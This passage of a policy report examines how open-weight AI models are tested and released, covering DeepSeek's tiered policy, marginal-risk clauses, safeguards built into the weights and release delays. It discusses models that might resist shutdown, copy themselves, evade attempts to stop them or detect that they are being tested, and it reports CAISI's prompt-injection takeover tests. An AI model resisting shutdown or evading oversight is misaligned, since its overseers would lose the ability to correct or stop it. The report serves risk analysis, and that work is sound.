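| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Removed | Yes | o3 and three open models |
| Meta, Code World Model, May 2026 | Left in place | No | Three open models |
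| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Left in place | No | Leading closed and open models |

When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models, it switched off the closed models' service filters but left every model's trained refusals in place. To check that its copy of GLM-5.2 worked properly, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

For hacking, this probably made little difference. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. In biology, CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones. The Next Web reported that the model refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation. These results describe how easily someone could misuse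 the model as published, but a capability limit requires more information than that.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a programming model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 10 of 40 professional hacking challenges, compared with 11 for gpt-oss-120b, 10 for Qwen3-Coder and 7 for Llama 4 Maverick. None of the four broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that the model added no frontier risk beyond what was already available, and published the weights.

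Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It acknowledged that a fuller test would include such fine-tuning. It also noted that some models described a solution in general terms instead of carrying it out, possibly because of their safety training.

Tests of open weights should assume the most capable person likely to share a modified copy. Assuming an unskilled attacker is more appropriate for a hosted model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and points out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Ordinary users can then run a version they could not have made themselves.

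*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers state, before testing, what they assume about an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI and Meta both stated some of these assumptions, so outsiders can tell that "no significant added risk" meant different things in the two reports.

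Comparing each new model with existing open ones also lets the accepted level of danger creep upward. OpenAI justified gpt-oss partly by comparing it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Meta's later report on Code World Model included gpt-oss in the baseline. Code World Model was too weak for this to matter, but the same process could justify releasing stronger models. Suppose a rule lets each release beat the best open model by two points. After ten releases, open models could be 20 points more capable without any release breaking the rule. A fixed limit 10 points above the starting level would have stopped the sixth. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

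One problem with a fixed limit is that evaluators can find a dangerous ability but cannot prove that none exists. The machine-learning professor David Krueger made this point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. That month, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that clear answers might soon become impossible. Anthropic could still offer the model and watch how people used it, but a developer who published weights with the same doubt could not later correct a mistake.

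Test scores can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that success on written or simulated biology tasks may not predict success in a laboratory, and that a model may score well because its training data resembled the test. A model could therefore exceed a limit without being dangerous in practice. A dangerous model could also pass if nobody tested it after adversarial training, as the paper recommends doing before release.

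### Safeguards inside the weights

Since users can discard a service's filters, developers have tried to build protection into the model itself, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that users can extract less of it later. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about biological threats. One method used less than 1 percent of the computing power of the training that followed, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Models trained on filtered data resist later harmful training much better than models whose developers tried to remove the knowledge afterwards.

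OpenAI filtered harmful material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way. When neither model refused to answer, they scored about the same on biology, so the filter had evidently removed little that the tests measured.

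Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may also gain little by putting the biology data back, but they did not test this. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filter matter, but that it is hard to say which ones because developers seldom publish how much data they removed. Filtering seems to work best on a whole scientific field, and has worked less well on a few niche topics or on general behavior such as refusing harmful requests.

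Even if filtering keeps dangerous information out of a model's training data, someone can supply that information through a search tool or a document, and a model with good scientific reasoning may still be able to use it. Filtering may also work poorly against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that had learned no biology could still be good enough at programming and using tools to avoid being shut down.

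Another approach is tamper resistance, which means training a model so that its safeguards are hard to change later. Related methods, called unlearning, try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, unlearning has so far tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a very small amount of unrelated training has undone the effects of some of the best methods. Evaluations of such safeguards can also make them look more durable than they are.

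Casper and colleagues write that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only try to make this expensive. That might still be worthwhile, because a safeguard that costs $1 million to remove would stop most individuals until someone who could afford it shared the modified model. A release rule should therefore give such safeguards little credit unless independent testers have tried hard to break them. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss research on these safeguards and call for more investment in it.

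### What weights gain after release

A test covers only the methods available at the time, and people keep finding better prompts, tools and ways of training. The prompt alone can change a model's scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

Llama 3 405B is a common example of how far such gains might go. Meta released its weights in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers released s1, a dataset of about 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Some people argue that anyone could then have cheaply trained the Llama model to reason at length before answering, which they could not have done in July 2024.

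The example is only partly right. The s1 researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, a much smaller model than Llama 3 405B, so the claim about Llama is an extrapolation. But Qwen2.5 was also public before the dataset existed, and it did become better at reasoning, so the general point is right. The consequences were limited because DeepSeek had already published R1, an open reasoning model that was cheaper to run than Llama 3 405B. An upgrade to an old model shortens a shutdown window only if it makes that model more capable than every other open model.

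OpenAI's worst-case training didn't produce a comparable jump in hacking, probably because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in reasoning and tool use. The largest gains after release may come from methods that nobody knew about at the time, so tests before release can't include them.

A model can also become more dangerous simply because running it gets cheaper. Wallace and colleagues estimated how often gpt-oss would solve a professional hacking challenge if an attacker kept trying. They used this formula, in which p is the inferred chance of success in one try, k is the number of tries and α reflects how similar the tries are:

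chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

If α is 1, the tries are independent, and with an assumed p of 5 percent an attacker would need about 27 tries for a 75 percent chance of success. If α is 0.5, because the model keeps making the same mistakes, the attacker would need about 730. For gpt-oss, the researchers estimated 367. That many tries would probably attract attention on a live network, but a well-funded attacker could make them privately while searching open-source code for flaws. More people will be able to afford this as computing gets cheaper.

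A capability limit can include a margin for later gains. Suppose the limit on a hacking test is 45, and a model scores 40 after worst-case training. If new methods add eight points within a year, the published model will exceed the limit by three. A 10-point margin would have kept the model private, but it would also have blocked weaker models that never improved as much. Nobody has measured how large the margin should be.

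The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests whenever a developer materially changes the model's training, tools or form of release, and periodic reviews of whether the threshold is still right. Once the weights are public, the developer can only use new test results to warn people. Repeating the test at the end of a hosted period is more useful, because the developer can still cancel publication. If Meta had hosted Llama 3 405B for a year before releasing its weights, the s1 results would have arrived about five months before the release decision.

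### Testing for loss of control

Most of these tests measure whether a model could help a person cause harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a third category, AI self-improvement, which is closer to loss of control. A model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on repairing software, reproducing code changes made by its own staff and replicating published AI research, and found no improvement over its closed models.

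OpenAI did not apply its worst-case training here. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model was far from the High threshold, and that more training was unlikely to help much because the model had already been trained on similar tasks. That was reasonable in 2025, but skipping this training for a stronger model would be a serious omission, because models that can speed up AI research are among those for which being able to shut down every copy matters most.

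Skill at AI research is also weak evidence of whether a model would resist being stopped. Meta tested Code World Model for undesirable tendencies and found them about as often as in most open models, though gpt-oss-120b showed them much less often. Meta called this evaluation preliminary, and its official risk rating covered only hacking and chemical and biological threats.

CAISI tested whether hidden instructions in emails, calendar events and documents could take over an agent running on GLM-5.2. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded, but new attacks developed by CAISI's automated system succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against American closed models. The test covered takeover by an outsider, not a model acting on a goal of its own.

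The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* does not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse. Z.ai and Concordia AI found no substantial evidence that publishing weights worsens it, and they promise to add it if evidence appears. But publication can make a fault more dangerous without making it more likely, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Their framework makes this point about misuse and accidents. If they wait for evidence, the first clear case might also involve a model that people have already downloaded.

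Tests of a model's tendencies are a weak basis for a release rule. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Further training on harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's safety behavior, so a good result for the original weights may not hold for the versions people use.

A limit meant to prevent loss of control would therefore have to be based mainly on what the model could do if it had a harmful goal. Testers would first give the model the same kind of worst-case training that OpenAI used for biology and hacking, then test whether it could copy itself to other machines, obtain money and computing power, keep running without help and evade attempts to stop it. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss and the 2026 assessments by Meta and CAISI did not include such a test.

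## What developers have written into their policies

Developers still mostly decide for themselves when to publish weights, and several have written down how they decide. DeepSeek's rules are the most relevant to keeping the ability to shut a model down, because the company decides on hosted access and on weights separately. It also counts losing that ability among the dangers.

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, the large-scale harms that very capable models could cause. A year earlier it had published V3.2 with no mention of safety tests before release. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that skipping such tests would be extremely irresponsible. The summary was gone from DeepSeek's website by December 4, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which used copies users had saved. DeepSeek may have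 removed it to correct it or because it had second thoughts. Until the company reposts it, the text is good evidence of what DeepSeek was considering but weaker evidence of what it will do.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek assesses the risk of publishing a model's weights separately from the risk of offering hosted access. Permission to offer a model on the company's website or through its API doesn't cover releasing the weights (Exame, 2026), so a model could stay on DeepSeek's servers indefinitely.

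The assessment covers four areas:

- cyberattacks on a large scale;
- chemical and biological weapons, where the question is whether the model makes any step from design to use easier;
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception of large populations or of people who make important decisions;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

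In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that channel reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives the example that a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so is a different case from one that does. The distinction is sensible, but it relies partly on tests of a model's tendencies, which are unreliable when models can tell they are being tested.

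DeepSeek then compares the model with a reference set of open-weight models and another of frontier models, and assigns it a tier in each area.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the best open-weight model, below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, guardrail-free testing and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
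| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that leaves a safety margin, documented internally |

A red line is a level of risk the company considers unacceptable, and the margin is the distance between that line and the risk remaining after all protections. DeepSeek took its lines from version 2.0 of a risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is separate from the one Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. Its five lines span the four areas, and each depends on where the model would run, who or what would cause the harm, and what the model would contribute to it. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek as acknowledging that the lines are based mainly on expert judgment and an emerging international discussion.

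According to 刘, DeepSeek tests models without their guardrails before publishing them, including those in L1. The Chinese press mentions only switching off the hosted service's filters, which would make the test milder than OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss.

DeepSeek's L1 tier uses the stricter trailing rule, which compares a model with the best open model. L2 uses the looser trailing rule, which compares it with the best closed model, and adds a review. L3 sets a capability limit at the red line. None of the tiers sets a fixed delay.

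L2 is the important tier for the shutdown window. A release ends a window only if the model can do something no earlier open model could, which puts it in L2 or L3 in that area. An L1 release ends no window, provided DeepSeek has measured the right skills. Several Chinese releases of 2026 would have been L2 in at least one area. GLM-5.2, for instance, was probably ahead of other open models at hacking but behind closed ones.

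Staged release is the only L2 condition that involves time, and DeepSeek has to consider it but need not choose it. If the committee approved an L2 model quickly, DeepSeek could release its weights on the day of the hosted launch. The same is true of an L3 model with a documented margin, so a new capability might first become public in a model whose weights nobody can withdraw.

### A model that leads in one skill

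Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model called Kestrel. It scores 66 on a general index, where the best open model scores 70 and the best closed one scores 85. Its invented scores in the four risk areas are as follows.

| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | Kestrel | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 62 | 64 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 48 | 60 | 41 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 58 | 56 | L2 |
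| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 22 | L1 |

Kestrel falls under the L3 conditions regardless of its index score because, as Inc. Russia explains, one area is enough to trigger them. A trailing rule based on the index would have allowed the immediate release of the same weights, which have the strongest hacking ability of any model in the example.

DeepSeek could still offer Kestrel as a hosted service if the model passed the separate assessment for that channel. To publish the weights, the company would have to show that Kestrel's hacking ability stays clear of the red line. Otherwise, it could pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

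It is unclear how large the margin must be. If the red line could be expressed as a score of 70, Kestrel would be six points below it, and an eight-point gain after release would cross it. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists the size of the margin among the questions the whole industry has yet to settle.

Kestrel's tier can also drop without any change to Kestrel. When a closed rival scores 65 at hacking, Kestrel moves to L2 in that area. When another developer publishes an open model that scores 65, Kestrel moves to L1, and DeepSeek no longer needs a red-line analysis for hacking. The first change depends only on the progress of closed models, not on whether companies and governments have become better at withstanding attacks.

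The tiers also depend on which models DeepSeek puts into its reference sets and how it tests them. DeepSeek's own tests placed V4 Pro much closer to the frontier than CAISI's did. A developer that wants customers has a reason to report high scores, but under these rules a lower score in hacking means fewer conditions. Independent scores for each risk area would remove the incentive to report low ones.

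### Who decides, and what happens afterwards

DeepSeek's committee on the ethics of AI science and technology supervises the policy, reviews major revisions, receives reports of serious incidents, and approves weights in L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. The people who would lose customers if a model were withheld therefore help decide whether to withhold it. Özcan and colleagues raised the same objection to OpenAI's review of gpt-oss.

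DeepSeek promises to accompany each release with a model card that confirms the assessment, names the risk areas it covered, summarizes the results and gives the reasons for publishing. That would be a large change in China, where companies have published little of this. According to the Bulgarian report, SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 3.6 percent of them. But DeepSeek's card comes out with the weights, so a reader who finds a mistake in it can't prevent the release, and the company doesn't publish its evidence for an L3 margin.

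DeepSeek has also paid for an outside assessment of an updated V4 Pro. Concordia AI published the assessment on November 25, a week before the policy appeared. Because Concordia AI also helped write the red lines, a second evaluator with its own thresholds would be a useful check.

Once the weights are public, DeepSeek plans to watch press reports and research about the model and to take complaints through a published contact. Its license terms forbid the harms in the four areas, which may deter a company with a reputation to protect but has no effect on a model that copies itself. None of these measures can shut down a copy, and DeepSeek's options for unacceptable risk, such as pausing a release or changing the version, all apply before release. Hashim recounts that after the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered it could produce child sexual abuse material,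 and that copies still circulate widely even though it was later withdrawn.

Including loss of control is nevertheless a change for Chinese developers. Z.ai and Concordia AI had left it off their list of risks that publication makes worse. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, warned in the third version of its safety framework that the most powerful models might get around their protections and resist being shut down. The Bulgarian report attributes DeepSeek's policy directly to this shift in official thinking. That is plausible, but the company's own safety work could also explain it.

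### What other Chinese developers have disclosed

Alibaba and Tencent took a different approach in 2026, releasing advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. This corresponds to the last of DeepSeek's three options. Weakening a skill in one model doesn't commit a company to withholding the next, and both measures address misuse rather than loss of control.

Such a reduction in hacking ability also has to survive further training by users. The weaknesses of unlearning and data filtering apply here too, so evaluators need to measure how well the models hack after someone has tried hard to restore the ability.

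Moonshot announced the release date for Kimi K3's weights, and the British and American institutes tested the model before that date. An announced date resembles a fixed delay. It gives testers a few weeks in which their findings could still change the decision to release, but it doesn't specify which findings would do so.

Inc. Russia notes that if DeepSeek did keep its strongest models to itself, customers who need to run a model on their own machines could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot. DeepSeek would then lose business and might lengthen the shutdown window by only weeks.

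### The American frameworks

Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have also published frameworks for severe risks. The comparison below uses the 2025 versions, which the companies may since have replaced. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI described new controls from training to deployment and said it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, as 刘 reports.

| Framework | What decides a release | Who judges | Loss of control |
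|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Tier in each risk area, and red lines | Internal committee | One of four risk areas |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the model gives significant or unique help toward a catastrophe | Company leadership | Absent from the risk categories |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical capability levels | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Partly, through AI self-improvement |
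| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels and the protections in place | Company governance bodies | Yes, in early form |
| xAI, August 2025 | How often the model refuses dangerous requests, and how honest it is | The company | Yes, mainly through honesty |

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* affects weights most directly, since Meta wrote it while publishing its leading models. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would give significant help with a catastrophic scenario, Meta rates it High and keeps it inside the company until mitigations reduce the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk, Meta rates it Critical and stops development. Both thresholds are based on capability, but because of the word "uniquely", the Critical threshold also depends on what other models and tools already allow.

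OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability. Published weights come without filters or account monitoring, so for open models this requirement works much like a capability limit at the High level. OpenAI applied that limit to gpt-oss.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* suits a hosted service better than a published model. One of its criteria is that the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. That figure describes the model before anyone strips its refusals. For loss of control, xAI relies largely on a test of honesty, and requires the model to lie less than half the time. The company also reserves the right to shut a system down completely if continued operation would make a catastrophe materially more likely. For weights that xAI has published, this right would extend only to the copies on its own servers.

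Protecting weights against theft is a large part of the response to dangerous capabilities in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company recommends stronger security as models approach critical levels of capability, including in AI research. Publishing those models' weights would defeat the purpose of this security, so the framework implies a limit on publication for the models it covers.

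### Marginal-risk clauses

Several of these frameworks let a developer relax its standards based on what other developers do. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind says more generally that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

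Developers reason that if anyone can already download a dangerous model, keeping an equivalent one private protects hardly anybody, while defenders and researchers lose the use of it. Google DeepMind adds that some precautions have much less value for society unless most developers take them. A careful company that holds back alone may lose its customers, and with them some of its influence over how the industry behaves. The same conclusion holds for misuse in Commey's welfare model when adversaries find substitutes quickly.

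The difficulty is the rising baseline that Wallace and colleagues warned about, since each release counts as existing risk for the next. Let r be the yearly chance of a catastrophe made possible by open models, and let d be the largest increase that a developer regards as insignificant. After n releases that each respect the clause,

r_n ≤ r_0 + n × d

The right-hand side has no upper limit. If d is 0.2 percentage points and a new leading open model appears every two months, the clause permits an increase of 1.2 points in a year and 6 points in five years, even though no single developer has added more than 0.2. The formula treats each step as equally large and ignores improving defenses, and the clause includes no check of whether they have lowered r between releases.

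The standard can slip through a single release as well as through small steps. Suppose three developers hold equally dangerous models. Two would withhold theirs, and the third has no limit. Once the third publishes, the other two can each calculate that their own release adds almost no risk, and publish as well. The least cautious developer able to build the model therefore sets the effective limit for all three. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the other developer doesn't help much here, because it is easy to be more protective than a rival that has published its weights.

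Public benchmarks tend to overstate what open models can do, so a developer that uses a rival model's public scores as its baseline may overestimate the existing danger and underestimate what its own release adds. The developer should test both models the same way, preferably on private tasks.

The marginal argument is much weaker for loss of control than for misuse. A criminal who already has one good hacking model gains little from a second, but each new model may have its own hidden fault. Suppose every model of a certain ability independently has a 1 percent chance of a fault that would make it resist shutdown. The chance that at least one of five published models has such a fault is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 percent. The fifth release adds 0.96 percentage points, almost as much as the first, even though it brings no new capability.

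In practice the faults would not be independent, since developers train on similar data and on one another's outputs. That lowers the chance that at least one model has a fault, but means that a fault in one model probably appears in several. Shutting down the hosted version of one would leave the same fault in other models that are still running. So a developer can reasonably claim a low marginal risk of misuse for a model that only matches existing ones, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to loss of control.

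DeepSeek partly addresses this by recording each harm's severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution. A long series of small steps would show up in the cumulative contribution. But the limits are in the red-line analysis, which DeepSeek requires only for L2 and L3.

That leaves a gap in L1. Suppose the red line for hacking corresponds to a score of 70, and another developer publishes a model that scores 75. A new DeepSeek model that scores 74 is weaker than the best open model, so it is in L1 and goes through the ordinary assessment. DeepSeek could still find the remaining risk unacceptable and refuse to publish, but L1 would not prompt it to check the red line. Requiring a red-line analysis for every model above a fixed score in a risk area, whatever its tier, would close the gap. However, DeepSeek would then sometimes have to withhold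 a model weaker than one anybody can download, which marginal-risk clauses are meant to prevent.

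## What developers have released, and how late

Developers that publish weights usually do so on the day they launch the model or within a few weeks. Among the ten prominent models in the table, the only ones whose weights came out months later were OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and two older models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Some of the ten have not had their weights released. Commey collected the dates for GPT-2, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 from the developers' announcements. OpenAI never hosted GPT-2, so its delay is counted from the announcement.

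| Model | First hosted or announced | Weights published | Interval | Stated reason for waiting | Position on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019 | 264 days | Time to study misuse | Outsiders had already copied it |
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | About 4 months | None | Behind GPT-4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 23, 2024 | Same day | None | | Best open model, close to the best closed ones by Meta's account |
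| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | About 12 months | Grok 3 had to run stably first | Behind the best open and closed models |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | Same day | None | | Best open reasoning model, about level with OpenAI's o1 by DeepSeek's account |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Apparently never | | None | |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 5, 2025 | Same day | None, after two postponements | More work on the model, then safety tests | Near the best open models, below o3 |
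| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | Apparently the same day | None | | Strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, about 8 months behind closed ones |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | 11 days | None | Ahead of GLM-5.2, behind the best closed models |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 6, 2026 | October 29, 2026 | 23 days | Security tests | Behind Chinese open models overall, perhaps ahead at hacking |

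The two hosted periods of 2026 were far shorter than the 15-week response time assumed earlier. A fault that appears on average once in a year of use would have about a 3 percent chance of appearing during an 11-day wait and about a 6 percent chance during a 23-day wait.

A long delay can also fail to extend the time in which AI of a given capability can be shut down. xAI withheld the weights of Grok 2 for a year, but by then the more capable DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were public.

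A short wait before releasing weights matters most when a model leads in some skill. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) reported on launch day that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building web pages, although it trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index. If no earlier model had reached that level, there were 11 days in which a model with that skill could still be shut down. Building good websites is no reason to shut down a model, but an open model that took the lead in hacking on the same schedule would also leave only 11 days to do so.

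### GPT-2 and what OpenAI learned

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, which was new in 2019, and OpenAI was unsure whether people would use it for harmful purposes such as phishing emails. So it published a small version first, then two larger ones, and finally the full model. In a comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) explained that this "staged release" was meant to give people time to study the models and let the company evaluate the effects of each stage. After seeing no significant misuse, it was confident enough to publish the rest.

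The evidence behind that decision was thin. People ran the smaller versions on their own machines, so OpenAI had no logs and could learn of misuse only if it came to light some other way. Finding little misuse of a small model is also weak evidence about how people would use a larger one that writes better. OpenAI could have cancelled the next stage but could not have recalled the versions it had already published.

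In August 2019 two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the largest version of GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. After that, OpenAI's delay kept only its own copy from the public.

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a much more capable model, only through its API. One reason was that the revenue would pay for its research, safety and policy work. Another was that it could respond to misuse more easily through an API, whereas with an open model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

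Later experience supported the second reason. OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI told NTIA this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the groups could have run the models on their own hardware. OpenAI sells hosted access, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning holds for any developer.

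OpenAI also told NTIA that it can learn only so much in a laboratory and can't predict all the ways people will abuse a model. That is a good argument for hosting a model for a period before publishing its weights. But OpenAI didn't do this with gpt-oss. Internal teams and outside reviewers tested the model, but the public couldn't use it until its weights were published.

### xAI's promises

When xAI launched Grok 3 for paying subscribers in February 2025, it planned to release Grok 2 openly once Grok 3 was stable, which it expected within a few months, according to Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*. xAI released the Grok 2 weights in August, and Musk then wrote that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, around February 2026.

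On February 9, 2026, Elon Musk answered "Yes" to a user who asked whether xAI would open-source Grok 3, according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI appears not to have published the weights since.

It did, however, release the source code of Grok Build, its programming assistant, in July 2026, after researchers found that earlier versions had copied users' entire code repositories to the company's servers. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026), users can inspect the assistant and run it locally. The release included the program, its interface and its extensions, but not the weights of Grok 4.5, the model behind it. By then, Musk's promise about Grok 3 was nearly five months overdue.

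xAI has not presented these delays as a safety measure. Waiting until a successor is running well probably protects the paid service from a free version of itself, although the company hasn't said so.

### Why developers waited

Developers most often give safety testing as the reason for a delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on July 12, 2025, that gpt-oss would not launch the following week as planned because the company needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying "This one can't be deprecated". OpenAI released the weights about three weeks after the original date.

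The French developer Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on October 6, 2026, and said it would release the weights later that month, once security tests were complete, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave the release date as October 27. Mistral released the weights on October 29, two days after that date but within the end-of-month deadline in its own announcement.

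No developer in the table said it was waiting so that defenders could prepare. Mistral came closest by giving cybersecurity experts and government authorities a version with fewer safety restrictions before publication, but the stated purpose was to test what the model could do. Selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, also get a specialized version. Three weeks is little time for defensive work, since users took about nine weeks just to install a patch in Landolt and colleagues' game.

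OpenAI had proposed such a head start in its comment to NTIA. If tests showed that a model posed severe risks to public safety, its developer might notify infrastructure providers or limit hosted access, so that others would have the time and motivation to build protections. OpenAI compared this to the embargoes that security researchers place on disclosing software flaws. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss posed no such risk, so it has not had to try this on an open model.

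Mistral argues that delay can hurt defenders too. By its own count, reported by ITPro, its model solved 93 percent of the exercises in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and other closed models solved almost none because they refused some of the steps. The closed models could probably have solved many of the exercises without those refusals, so the comparison measures what a customer can get from each model. That may matter more than underlying ability to a security team that has to prove a flaw is real before fixing it.

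Only OpenAI openly gave revenue as a reason for withholding a model, GPT-3, which it never published. Moonshot had a financial reason to publish Kimi K3 soon. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own computers, spreading it well beyond Moonshot's servers.

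In its posts, as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot promised the weights by July 27 but gave no reason for the delay. Engineering work may explain some of it, since Moonshot published the weights with a 47-page technical report that includes details of how to run the model, but that is only a guess from what the company released.

Developers gave engineering reasons in a few other cases. In June 2025, before the safety postponement, Altman delayed gpt-oss until later in the summer, saying his researchers had done something unexpected that needed more time. xAI's wait for a stable Grok 3 also appears to be for engineering reasons. Mistral was still training Large 4 when it opened the preview and expected large improvements within weeks.

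### The ability to withdraw a model

None of the developers in the table said that it delayed releasing its weights to keep the ability to withdraw the model. OpenAI came closest when it explained why it was keeping GPT-3 on its own servers, but its concern was misuse, and it was not planning to publish the weights later. Clark, in the remark about gpt-oss, treated the loss of that ability as a reason for more testing. OpenAI didn't use the extra weeks to run the model as a service it could still stop.

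Mistral presents the same loss of control as an advantage for customers. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, said that once a model is out, "it’s impossible to contain access", according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. For an organization that fears being cut off, the risks that open weights protect against would include a government able to withdraw the model everywhere.

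Control of a model can pass to others quickly, as it did with Kimi K3. Before releasing the weights, Moonshot could turn away new subscribers to its hosted service. On July 27, the day the weights came out, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most of them charged the same price as Moonshot.

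The model's size limits who can run it. The download is 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips, so in the first weeks a government might have been able to cut off most users through a few hosting companies. Commey's point that a "downloadable" model can be far from "usable" applies to shutting a model down as well as to using it.

The licenses of the two newest models may help with this. Under Moonshot's license, a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in 12 months must sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Anyone offering Mistral Large 4 as a service to others needs a commercial license from Mistral.

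Such agreements would give the developer a list of its largest hosts and could require them to stop running a model on request. The terms reported so far are commercial and contain no shutdown clause. The agreements would not cover smaller hosts, people who ignore the license, or organizations that run the model only for themselves.

### What changed during the intervals

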